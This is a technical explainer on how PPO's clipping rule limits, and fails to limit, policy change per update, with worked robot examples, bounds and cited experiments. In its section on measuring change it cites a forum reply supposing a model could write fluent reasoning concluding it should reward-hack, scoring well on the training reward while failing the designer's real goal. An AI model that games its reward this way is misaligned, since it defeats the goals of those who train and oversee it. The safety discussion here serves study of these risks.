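# PPO clipping as a limit on how far behavior changes per update

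## Why policy updates are limited at all

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. More recently, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) called it the de facto standard for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning.

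PPO improves a system in rounds. Within each round, a rule called clipping removes the incentive to move the system's behavior far from where it was when the round began. The original purpose of clipping was to keep training stable. Some writers on AI safety have hoped that rules of this kind could also limit sudden changes in what a system does. Whether clipping can do this depends on what it limits and why the limit was introduced.

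PPO trains a *policy*, a rule (here a neural network) that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. For a robot, the state might be its sensor readings and the action a motor command. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The current policy runs for a while to produce a batch of states, actions and rewards. An optimizer then changes the network's parameters in a series of small *gradient steps*, which make the better actions more likely. The gradient steps on one batch make up one *update*, which turns the *old policy* into the new one. The new policy then produces the next batch.

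### One state, three actions

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can turn left, go straight or turn right, and the old policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the robot follows the old policy after this choice, its expected future reward is 12 for turning left, 10 for going straight and 5 for turning right. The old policy's average at the junction is therefore 10. The *advantage* of an action is its expected reward minus this average, which gives +2 for left, 0 for straight and −5 for right. In practice, the expected rewards and advantages are unknown, so the training program estimates them, often with a value function, which is a learned prediction of future reward from a state.

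Now an update shifts the probabilities.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Probability ratio | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Advantage | +2 | 0 | −5 |

PPO uses the *probability ratio*, which is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. The clip range is often 0.8 to 1.2, so the ratio for "left" has just reached the upper limit and the ratio for "right" is already below the lower one.

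Two other measures compare the whole set of probabilities at once. *Total variation* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. It lies between 0 and 1. A TV of 0.10 means that no action or group of actions has gained or lost more than 0.10 of probability at this junction. TV also equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1 over actions sampled from the old policy.

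*KL divergence* is the average, under the old policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of old probability to new. It is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. For the junction it is about 0.0211 nats. Swapping the old and new policies gives 0.0207, and because the order matters, OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* describes KL divergence as something like a distance but not exactly one. By Pinsker's inequality, TV squared is at most half the KL divergence, so limiting KL divergence also limits TV. For the junction, TV squared is 0.0100 and half the KL divergence is 0.0105.

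### Why old data predict only nearby policies

With the new probabilities, the average advantage at the junction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.45. This is a local improvement, but it is harder to tell whether the robot does better over its whole route.

The *return* of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) use an exact identity for the difference between two policies' returns, which they trace to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Under this identity, the new policy's return minus the old policy's return equals 1/(1−γ) times the average of the old policy's advantages, taken over the states the *new* policy visits and the actions it takes there.

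The old policy collected the batch, so the batch cannot supply that average. The usual solution is to average over the states the old policy visited and use the probability ratio to correct for the change in action probabilities. The result is the *surrogate objective*, which these algorithms maximize in place of the true return. At the old policy, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. However, the slope does not determine how small the step must be.

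The surrogate's error comes from changes in which states the policy visits. If the robot turns left more often, it spends more time in the corridors on the left, and the batch may hold few samples from there. A bad habit in those corridors then lowers the surrogate only slightly, even though it greatly reduces the real return. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's action values are a good guide to another policy's performance when the two visit similar states, which is ensured when the policies are similar.

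The *trust region* is the set of policies near enough for the surrogate to be reliable. The term comes from numerical optimization. *Natural, Trust Region and Proximal Policy Optimization*, from appliedAI, explains that trust-region methods in that field build a simple model of a function around the current point and restrict the next step to the area where the model is reliable. After each step, the method compares the actual improvement with the predicted improvement. If the actual improvement is too small a fraction of the predicted one, the method rejects the step and shrinks the region. PPO as published has no such check, so the next batch comes from whatever policy the gradient steps have produced.

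### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford started from the greedy update, in which the new policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. This works well when the estimates are perfect, but estimation errors can make the new policy worse than the old one by as much as 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error, so improvement from one step to the next isn't guaranteed.

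In their remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, the new policy follows the old one with probability 1−α in each state and the greedy one with probability α. The method limits α, and since the old and new policies agree at least a share 1−α of the time, the TV between them cannot exceed α in any state. Kakade and Langford proved that the new policy improves on the old one if α is small enough and the greedy policy has a positive average advantage over the states the old policy visits, even if the greedy policy is not better in every state.

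Guaranteeing improvement can require very small updates. In conservative policy iteration, the new policy follows the greedy policy in a fraction α of decisions and the current policy in the rest. Setting α = (1−γ)A/4R guarantees an improvement of A²/8R, where A is the greedy policy's average advantage over the current policy and R is the largest possible reward per step, on a scale where returns run from 0 to R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a respectable A of 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the greedy policy in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The guarantee is also hard to preserve with neural networks. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the method still lacks a version for approximate value functions that guarantees improvement at every step.

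### The improvement bound and its size

Mixtures of policies are awkward to store and to train. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by putting TV in the place of the mixing weight. In the form that Qi and colleagues print, the bound reads:

new return − old return ≥ surrogate gain − [2ξγ/(1−γ)²] × (maximum TV)²

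Here ξ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and the maximum TV is the TV in the state where the policy changed most. The surrogate is wrong only when the new policy visits different states and its average advantage in those states is not zero. Each of these effects grows in proportion to TV, so TV appears squared. The factor 1/(1−γ), about 100 steps at γ = 0.99, also appears twice, once because rewards add up over that many steps and once because an early deviation changes all the states after it.

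The right-hand side is zero if the policy stays the same, so any new policy that makes it positive has a higher return. If an algorithm maximized it at every update, the policy could never get worse. This guarantee, called "monotonic improvement", assumes that the advantages are known exactly.

How much is it worth in practice? Let γ be 0.99 and suppose that the policy changes everywhere about as much as at the junction, with a TV of 0.1. This is an ordinary amount. In the PPO paper's own illustration, the first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ended at a KL divergence of about 0.02, which by Pinsker's inequality is compatible with an average TV of up to 0.1. The penalty is then

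2 × 0.99 / 0.01² × 0.1² × ξ = 198ξ.

The surrogate gain is much smaller than the penalty of 198ξ. In any one state, a TV of 0.1 can raise the average advantage by at most 2 × 0.1 × ξ = 0.2ξ, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) = 100 gives a ceiling of 20ξ. So even with the largest possible gain, the bound guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than 178ξ. This is weaker than the limit available without the bound at these settings, since the exact identity, with the same cap of 0.2ξ per state, already rules out any fall of more than 20ξ.

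If anything, the constant 2 makes the penalty too small. Schulman and colleagues' original theorem for general policies uses 4, which raises the penalty to 396ξ. The 2 comes from their restatement of the result for mixtures, where it multiplies a different quantity from ξ. Even with the 2, the bound can certify an improvement only if the TV stays below (1−γ)/γ, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, in every state. A shorter horizon helps, since at γ = 0.9 the penalty for a TV of 0.1 is 1.8ξ against a ceiling of 2ξ, which leaves just enough room to certify an improvement. At γ = 0.999, the penalty is roughly 20,000ξ against a ceiling of 200ξ. Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, where the formula divides by zero, so responses of finite length need a separate bound.

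### From TRPO to PPO

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) notes that the penalty from its theorem would make the steps very small, so it replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the KL divergence between the old and the new policy. Limiting the divergence in every state would require an impractical number of constraints, so in each update TRPO limits the average over the states in the batch instead of the maximum over all states. In the paper's experiments, limiting the average performed similarly to limiting the maximum, and returns mostly rose steadily.

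Achiam and colleagues later proved a bound for the average version. The return can fall by no more than √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400ε, while the identity already limits any loss to 100ε. The theorem explains why closeness matters and how the risk grows with the size of the change, but the support for the step sizes used in practice is experimental. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still uses the bound as its starting point for training language-model agents.

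Schulman and colleagues designed PPO as a simpler alternative to TRPO, which needs second-order calculations and does not fit networks that use dropout or share parameters between the policy and the value function. A simpler method is to take many plain gradient steps on the same batch, which makes more use of data that are hard to collect. They report that without a limit, this often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore clips the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for each sampled action. Once that ratio has left the clip range in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not increase that action's contribution to the objective.

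"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares training with clipping, with a penalty on KL divergence, and with neither. Each variant was run three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks and scored on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with a range of ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the KL penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task, a running "half cheetah", where training left the policy far worse than random. This way of training therefore needed some limit on policy updates, and clipping worked best of the limits tested.

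Clipping still restrains updates more weakly than TRPO does. OpenAI's companion teaching page, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, notes that the clipped version has no constraint. It removes the incentive for the new policy to move far from the old one, but the new policy can still end up too far away.

### Accuracy and caution

The reasons so far concern the accuracy of a prediction. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the same motive for the whole family of methods, which is that an update computed at one policy is only sure to be predictive near that policy. On this *accuracy reading*, distance from the old policy is harmless in itself, and one would take a bigger step if better data allowed it. OpenAI similarly describes the aim of both TRPO and PPO as taking the biggest possible improvement step without causing performance to collapse.

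On the *caution reading*, closeness matters for its own sake. People have watched the old policy act and found it tolerable, so a policy that acts much like it should be tolerable too. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) uses TRPO's KL limit to estimate how far the rate of unsafe behavior could rise in one update. It measures the difference between the old and new action distributions as one minus their overlap, which is the TV. For the robot at the junction, the overlap is 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90, so the TV is 0.10. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers keeping an agent near a familiar "base policy" a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies. That base policy, also called a *reference policy* in reinforcement learning, stays fixed, while the old policy in PPO changes with every update.

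A limit tight enough for accuracy may still be too loose for caution. When γ is zero, only the immediate reward counts. Later states no longer matter, so the penalty in the improvement bound disappears, whatever the TV. With exact advantages, the surrogate is then accurate for every possible new policy. If the robot goes from turning left half the time to always turning left, the surrogate correctly predicts a gain of 2 at the junction. Accuracy requires no limit here, even though the update moves half of the probability.

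A second gap is that the reward may not measure harm. Suppose the reward counts deliveries, and the corridor on the left runs through a hospital ward where the robot blocks the beds. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of deliveries contains no information about the beds. Achiam and colleagues consider a factory robot that could damage itself or injure people nearby, so they do not rely on the trust region for safety. Their method keeps TRPO's KL limit and adds separate limits on measured costs. An update can still exceed a cost limit, and the worst-case excess contains the same factor of 1/(1−γ)², so in theory it can be very large.

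Later work on safe reinforcement learning takes a similar view. *ProSh* (2025) notes that trust-region methods, including those with cost limits, do not formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) builds the cost limit into the shape of the trust region. If each update were solved exactly, a policy that started safe would never violate the limit. The exact update is impossible to compute, so the working algorithm approximates it and includes a recovery step for policies that have become unsafe.

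### Where one can measure change

Limiting an update also requires choosing what should stay close to its old value. The most obvious choice is the network's parameters, which an ordinary gradient method keeps close by taking small steps. This is a poor proxy for keeping behavior close, because OpenAI warns that parameter changes that look small can make a very large difference to performance. TRPO therefore limits changes in action probabilities instead. The probability ratio, total variation (TV) distance and KL divergence, as PPO and TRPO use them, all measure these changes one state at a time.

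Change can also be measured over *whole episodes*, or whole responses in the case of a language model. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities along the way. If the robot passes ten junctions like the one above, each with a ratio of 1.2, the chance that it turns left at all ten rises about sixfold, from about 0.001 to about 0.006. Another option is to measure change in the states a policy visits. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) compares limits on actions and on states in a grid world called "dangerous path", where only one action at each location moves the player forward. One version of the training limits the largest TV in action probabilities, and another limits the KL divergence between statistical summaries of the states that the old and new policies visit.

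The last level is *outcomes*, meaning what happens as a result of the model's actions, including any harm. Outcomes are the reason for caution, and they are the hardest level to measure. A forum post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, argues that the history from early policy gradients to PPO is good news for safety, because small changes in action probabilities make a model less likely to find a bizarre way to earn a high reward. The author concedes that it would be better to minimize the change in outcomes. A reply doubts even the modest claim. The replier's intuition is that a KL penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, so it keeps the text natural but leaves a model free to write fine paragraphs that conclude it should engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward while doing badly by the designer's real goal. Neither side offers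 measurements, and the improvement bound cannot settle the disagreement because it includes outcomes only through the reward.

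## What clipping does during one update

Clipping removes an incentive to move the policy further during an update, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move. Descriptions of PPO, however, often present it as such a limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, attributes PPO's stability to a restriction on how far one update can move the policy. How much weaker clipping is than a limit depends on the formula and on what the optimizer does with it over the many gradient steps of one update.

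### The clipped objective and its cases

For one sampled action with probability ratio r and estimated advantage A, PPO's objective is

min( r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A ).

The function "clip" leaves r unchanged if it is inside the clip range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. PPO maximizes the average of this expression over the batch, whereas the plain surrogate objective is the average of r × A.

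Each gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the average fastest. A sample influences that direction only if its own term still changes when r changes. With ε = 0.2, this depends on the sign of the advantage and the position of the ratio:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient raises the ratio | gradient raises the ratio | zero gradient |
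| Negative advantage | zero gradient | gradient lowers the ratio | gradient lowers the ratio |

An action with a positive advantage adds more to the objective as its ratio rises to 1.2, and the amount stays constant above that. An action with a negative advantage subtracts less as its ratio falls to 0.8, and the amount stays constant below that. An action with zero advantage contributes no gradient.

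A ratio can also move the wrong way, for instance when a good action becomes less likely, and the minimum in the formula allows the update to correct this. Without it, the objective would be clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A alone, and a good action whose ratio had fallen below 0.8 would have no gradient to raise it again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly. With the minimum, clipping removes the gradient only when the change in the ratio has improved the objective.

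PPO pulls some ratios back. The pull on a bad action grows as the action becomes more likely, because the gradient of r × A is proportional to r. A bad action that has become five times as likely has five times the weight it had at the start. But PPO does not pull back a ratio that has moved in the direction its advantage favors, which is the direction training normally moves it.

At the delivery robot's junction, "left" has a ratio of 1.20 and an advantage of +2, which gives a term of 2.4. "Right" has a ratio of 0.75 and an advantage of −5. Its unclipped term is −3.75 and its clipped term is 0.8 × (−5) = −4, so PPO uses the smaller value, −4. Weighting the terms by the old probabilities gives 0.40 for the clipped objective and 0.45 for the unclipped surrogate. Moving the policy further in the same direction would raise the surrogate but leave the clipped objective at 0.40.

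There is another way to write the same objective. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, use the fact that its gradient matches that of a *hinge loss*, a standard loss for training classifiers. For each sample the loss is

|A| × max( 0, ε − s × (r − 1) ),

where s is +1 for a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one. A classifier trained this way pays for every example that has not yet cleared a margin on the correct side, and pays nothing for an example beyond the margin, however far beyond it lies. In PPO the margin is ε. The optimizer therefore tries to move every sampled ratio by at least ε in the favored direction. Nothing in the loss sets a maximum.

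### The first gradient step

At the start of an update the new policy is the same as the old policy, so every ratio r equals 1 and lies inside the clipping range, whatever the value of ε. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, the first gradient step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. It is also identical to a step of the older policy gradient method, which raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, because r and log r have the same gradient at r = 1.

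If training takes only one gradient step per batch, clipping never acts. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *A2C is a special case of PPO* by comparing PPO with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which takes one ordinary policy-gradient step on each batch and has no clipping. They trained both on CartPole, a small task in which a cart balances a pole. PPO took a single step on each whole batch, and they matched the other settings: the same optimizer and learning rate, five time steps per batch, no normalization of advantages and no value clipping. After 3,000 time steps, the two programs had produced the same network, and the sums of the parameters in each layer agreed to four decimal places.

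Most PPO implementations divide the batch into minibatches and pass over it several times. A batch of 2,048 time steps, the size PPO uses for simulated robots, makes 32 minibatches of 64, so ten passes make 320 gradient steps. Only the first step is certain to be free of clipping, because the parameters have changed by the time the second minibatch is used. A sample can therefore be outside the clipping range before it has contributed to any step.

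*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) bases its convergence proof on treating an update as one true policy-gradient step followed by steps along a surrogate gradient. The error of the surrogate gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the current parameters and the old ones. For an update of K gradient steps of size η, the later steps add an error term to the convergence bound proportional to η²(K−1)(2K−1). This term is zero for a single step, and at a fixed step size it more than quadruples when K goes from 10 to 20. The paper's clipping rule differs slightly from the usual one because it drops every sample outside the clipping range, regardless of the sample's advantage.

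### After a ratio leaves the range

A sample with zero gradient no longer affects the direction of the next step. Its ratio can still change, and how far depends heavily on the step size.

Suppose the policy at the junction consists of three scores, one per action, and a softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. As before, the old probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the advantages are +2, 0 and −5. The first gradient is +1 for the score of "left", 0 for "straight" and −1 for "right". The table shows plain gradient ascent on the clipped objective with ε = 0.2, first with a small step size and then with a large one.

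| | Ratio of "left" | Ratio of "straight" | Ratio of "right" | TV from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.1, after 1 step | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| after 2 steps | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| after 3 steps | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| after 4 steps or more | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Step size 1, after 1 step or more | 1.57 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With small steps, the policy stops near the edge of the clipping range, so clipping roughly limits how far it moves. With a step size of 1, the first step takes "left" from a probability of 0.50 to 0.78 and "right" from 0.20 to 0.04. Clipping cannot affect that step. Afterwards, both ratios lie where the gradient is zero, so the policy stays at its new position for the rest of the update. Ordinary clipping does not pull it back. A penalty on distance would, and some later methods add a "rollback" term to do this. Engstrom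 and colleagues conclude that the steepness of the surrogate determines the step's size, and that the policy can end up arbitrarily far from the trust region.

With the small steps, an action's probability can keep changing after clipping has set its own gradient to zero. After two steps, the ratio for "right" is below 0.8, and its own gradient is zero from then on. The ratio still falls to 0.72 because "left" has not yet reached 1.2, and raising the probability of "left" lowers the probabilities of the other actions. "Straight" loses about a sixth of its probability in the same way, although its advantage is zero and it never contributes to the gradient.

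Momentum adds to the movement because the optimizer keeps going for a while after the current gradient has vanished. For PPO, Schulman and colleagues suggest the optimizer Adam, which steps along a running average of recent gradients. In the simplest form of momentum, each step repeats 90% of the previous step and adds the new gradient. If the gradient drops to zero, the next ten steps together move 5.9 times as far as the last step before the drop.

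The full training objective also includes terms that clipping does not limit. Schulman and colleagues include an optional entropy bonus, which favors policies that spread their probability over more actions. If the policy and the value function share a network, the objective also includes the value prediction error. Both terms can change the action probabilities even when every sample in the batch has a zero policy gradient.

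### Samples that share parameters

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so a step that raises one sample's ratio usually changes the ratios of many others. This can push ratios far outside the clipping range even when the steps are tiny.

In this example, the robot's policy has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the robot has taken three actions, all with positive advantages. The logarithm of the ratio is 2θ for the action in the lobby, θ for the action at the lift and 10θ for the action on the ward, so raising θ raises all three ratios.

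When θ reaches about 0.091, the lobby ratio is 1.2 and clipping sets the lobby sample's gradient to zero. The lift ratio is only about 1.10, so the lift sample's gradient keeps raising θ until that ratio also reaches 1.2, at θ ≈ 0.182. By then the lobby ratio has risen to 1.2² = 1.44.

The ward ratio is now 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the old policy took that action 10% of the time, the new policy takes it 62% of the time. Clipping removed the ward sample's own gradient when θ passed 0.018, a tenth of its final value, and nothing has limited the ratio since. Smaller steps would not help, because the optimizer stopped where the least sensitive sample reached the edge of its clipping range, without overshooting. Given enough steps, even a very small positive advantage on the lift sample would produce the same result.

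If the ward action had a negative advantage instead, its ratio would be rising while the objective favored lowering it. Its gradient would then stay active, grow with the ratio and oppose the other two gradients. The objective does not resist further change in actions that other samples push further in the direction their own advantage already favors, or in actions missing from the batch, which have no term in the objective.

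Wang and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 2. It applies to a sample whose ratio is outside the range, on the side where clipping has removed its gradient. If the inner product of the whole clipped objective's gradient and the gradient of this sample's ratio has the same sign as the sample's advantage, then any sufficiently small step along the objective's gradient moves the ratio further from 1. The proof is short because the inner product is the initial rate at which the ratio changes along that step. For an action with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, a positive rate means the ratio rises further, and the same argument with the signs reversed covers ratios below 0.8.

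Both examples satisfy the condition. In the lobby, the ratio and the remaining objective both increase with θ. At the junction, the third small step lowers "right" from 0.77 to 0.74 and raises "left". The theorem covers a single small step of plain gradient ascent and gives no figure for how far the ratio will eventually go. Wang and colleagues found that the condition held often in their benchmark runs, so the theorem matters in practice.

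Wang and colleagues mention similar samples, optimization tricks and momentum as possible reasons the gradients line up. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) object that there is no evidence that an optimizer's accumulated averages cause the alignment, and they suspect the network's internal representation instead. Clipping a sample in one state limits how far the policy changes there only if steps taken for other states barely change it, which requires gradients for different states to be roughly at right angles. As training damages a network, more units in its last hidden layer stop responding and the features it computes for different states become multiples of one another, so the gradients point along the same line.

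One example has two states that share a single feature, whose value in one state is α times its value in the other. The same action has a positive advantage in both. If α is positive, each step for one state also raises the action's probability in the other, so steps for the state that reaches its limit later push the other state past its limit. If α is negative, each step for one state lowers the action's probability in the other, so the probability in one of the states can end up below its starting value even though the action was good in both.

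Moalla and colleagues also tried resetting Adam's running averages at each new batch and shortening one of the averages. On Atari games, both changes reduced how far the ratios went beyond the clip range. Both also improved the representation, so the test does not separate the two explanations. Resetting between batches also does not remove momentum within an update. Either way, the clip range does not control how strongly samples interact.

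### One ratio in range, the others free

Even a ratio that stays inside the range doesn't guarantee that the policy as a whole has changed little. PPO computes the ratio only for the action that the old policy took, and the probabilities of the other actions can still change. Wang and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that when there are at least three actions, the KL divergence from the old policy has no upper limit over the set of policies that keep one sampled action's ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε.

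In the proof, the sampled action's probability stays within the range while the probability of some other action moves toward zero. KL divergence includes the logarithm of the ratio of that other action's old probability to its new one, so it grows without limit. A similar construction works for continuous actions, such as motor commands drawn from a bell curve. If the curve keeps narrowing while its center shifts to hold the height at the sampled action constant, the KL divergence again goes to infinity.

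At the junction, suppose the robot turned left and the update produced these probabilities:

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New probability | 0.55 | 0.4499 | 0.0001 |
| Ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.0005 |

The only ratio that PPO computes is 1.10, well within the clipping range. But the robot's probability of turning right has fallen from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence is about 1.35 nats, roughly 64 times that of the junction's original update in the previous section, while the TV is about 0.20, only twice the original.

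The gap between these two measures is a reason to read the theorem carefully. Each further tenfold cut in the probability of "right" adds 0.46 nats of KL divergence, but the robot's behavior hardly changes and TV stays at about 0.20. KL divergence can therefore be infinite even when behavior changes only moderately. TV can also be large if the sampled action was rare. If that action has probability 0.01 under both the old and new policies, its ratio is exactly 1, but the new policy could move the remaining 0.99 of probability onto an action that the old policy almost never took. TV would then be close to 0.99.

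With only two actions, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, which removes most, but not all, of this freedom. If the old policy chose an action more than about 83% of the time, that action's probability can rise to 1 before its ratio reaches 1.2, leaving the other action with a probability of 0.

Theorem 3 describes changes that the clip range permits but that training may not produce. Raising the score of "left" lowers the probabilities of the other actions by the same proportion, so this step alone would not single out "right". Something else would have to affect "right" separately, such as samples from other states that share its parameters. A second visit to the same junction could also put "right" into the batch and give it its own term in the objective. In large problems, though, a policy seldom meets exactly the same state twice in one batch, so for most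 states the objective contains only one action.

### If every ratio stayed in range

If, however, the ratio of *every* action, sampled or not, lies between 0.8 and 1.2, TV can be at most ε/2 = 0.1, because TV is half the average distance of the ratio from 1. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021) likewise states that clipping "approximately bounds" the expected TV by ε/2. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) prove a looser bound, which gives 0.2.

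The KL divergence, which is the average of −ln r under the old policy, also cannot exceed −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 nats, because no ratio is below 0.8. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) state this bound in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*.

For most neural-network policies, the true limit is about eleven times smaller than the bound of 0.223. A softmax gives every action some probability and the new probabilities sum to 1, so the ratios must average exactly 1 under the old policy and cannot all be 0.8. The KL divergence is largest when half of the old probability has a ratio of 0.8 and half has a ratio of 1.2, which gives −½ ln(0.8 × 1.2) ≈ 0.0204 nats. This is close to the 0.02 that Schulman and colleagues measured after the first update on Hopper. The bound of 0.223 is needed only if the new policy can move probability to actions that the old policy never took.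 *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Binette, 2018) treats the general problem of how large a KL divergence can be for a given TV and given extremes of the ratio.

A limit of this kind would be valuable on the caution reading, because the rarer an action was, the less its probability could rise. If the old policy did something harmful once in 1,000 decisions in some state, the new policy could do it at most 1.2 times in 1,000 there. A TV limit of 0.1 alone would let that rate rise to about 101 in 1,000.

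Clipping does not guarantee this condition. It only removes the gradient for sampled actions whose ratios have moved past the clipping range in the direction the advantage favors. Sun and colleagues report that ratios in real training leave even the much wider range from 0.5 to 2. Li and colleagues state that clipping alone does not strictly limit KL divergence. "Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse" supplements clipping by estimating the TV from samples and lowering the learning rate when the estimate exceeds ε/2.

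### What ε controls

The convergence proof in "PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality" suggests that reducing the clip range ε makes updates more cautious only to a limited extent. For a variant of PPO, the paper proves that the gap between the best policy found so far and the optimal one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. The clip range affects only the constant in front of this rate. Huang and colleagues had expected a larger effect, because the strength of the KL penalty does affect the rate in the corresponding analysis of PPO with a penalty. Their explanation is that ε only determines whether a sample still counts toward the gradient, so it changes how many gradient steps take effect but not the size of each one.

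The same happens at the junction. With a step size of 0.1, the policy stops changing after four steps at ε = 0.2 and after two steps at ε = 0.1. With a step size of 1, the policy takes the same single step at both settings, and the ratio for "left" ends at 1.57. A tighter clipping range limits how far many small steps can move the policy, but it doesn't limit one large step.

The proof applies to an algorithm that differs from ordinary PPO. In each round, the algorithm computes a target policy by mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on the gradient, and then fits a wide two-layer network to that target. The reasoning about the yes-or-no test also applies to ordinary PPO, whose gradient contains the same test, but the rate of convergence may not hold for the networks people train in practice.

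A more recent analysis by Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, is closer to how PPO is normally run. It includes repeated use of a batch and a value function that is still learning. The analysis has to assume that the average KL divergence from the old policy stays within a fixed limit at every gradient step, because it does not derive a limit on policy change from clipping. Under this assumption, most ratios remain near 1 and clipping seldom acts.

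Su and colleagues' final bound includes clipping as a source of error because it distorts the gradient. That error term contains the KL budget multiplied by (1 + 1/ε)², which is 36 at ε = 0.2 and 121 at ε = 0.1, so narrowing the clip range weakens the guarantee for a fixed budget. A program could try to meet the budget by measuring KL divergence during the update and stopping early, but Su and colleagues caution that a measurement on the batch must be separately certified before it can be used in place of the average over all the states the old policy visits.

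## Measurements in control tasks and games

Most experiments on clipping use simulated robots or Atari games. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the policy controls the joints of robots such as Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a humanoid with 17 motors. In the Atari games, it takes the screen image as input and outputs a joystick move. Training in both takes little enough compute that researchers can compare the old and new policies after an update and train many agents with and without clipping.

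Wang and colleagues recount that in 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and others at MIT found that the probability ratios did not stay within the clip range in practice and attributed PPO's performance more to optimization tricks than to clipping. Later work has measured how far policies move during an update and how removing clipping affects the reward.

### Large ratios with a small average KL divergence

In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on the Humanoid task with standard PPO, TRPO and PPO-M, a stripped-down PPO that keeps clipping but drops the extra features of common implementations, such as reward scaling, value clipping and a learning rate that falls during training. Every 25 updates, they recorded the largest ratio in the batch and the mean KL divergence between successive policies.

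In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio consistently exceeded the upper limit of the clip range. It also did so in TRPO, which does not limit ratios. But with well-tuned settings, the mean KL divergence of all three algorithms stayed within the limit of 0.07 nats that TRPO used on this task. The results were similar on states and actions that the update had not used for training.

PPO and PPO-M used the same clip range of ε = 0.2, but KL divergence rose as training went on in PPO-M, while in standard PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Clipping cannot explain this difference, but the learning rate might, since PPO-M holds it fixed and standard PPO can lower it over time.

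How can the ratios break their limit while the KL divergence stays small? A robot's policy usually draws each motor command from a bell curve. Suppose an update shifts the center of the curve by the same amount in every state and leaves its width alone. The effects can then be calculated:

| Shift of the center, in standard deviations | KL divergence | TV | Ratios outside 0.8–1.2 | Typical largest ratio among 2,048 samples |
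|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 31% | about 2 |
| 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 59% | about 3.4 |

The largest ratios belong to commands far out in the tail of the old policy's probability curve, in the direction the center moved. These commands are rare both before and after the update, so they add little to the total variation distance. A policy can therefore have most of its ratios outside the clip range and still satisfy TRPO's limit.

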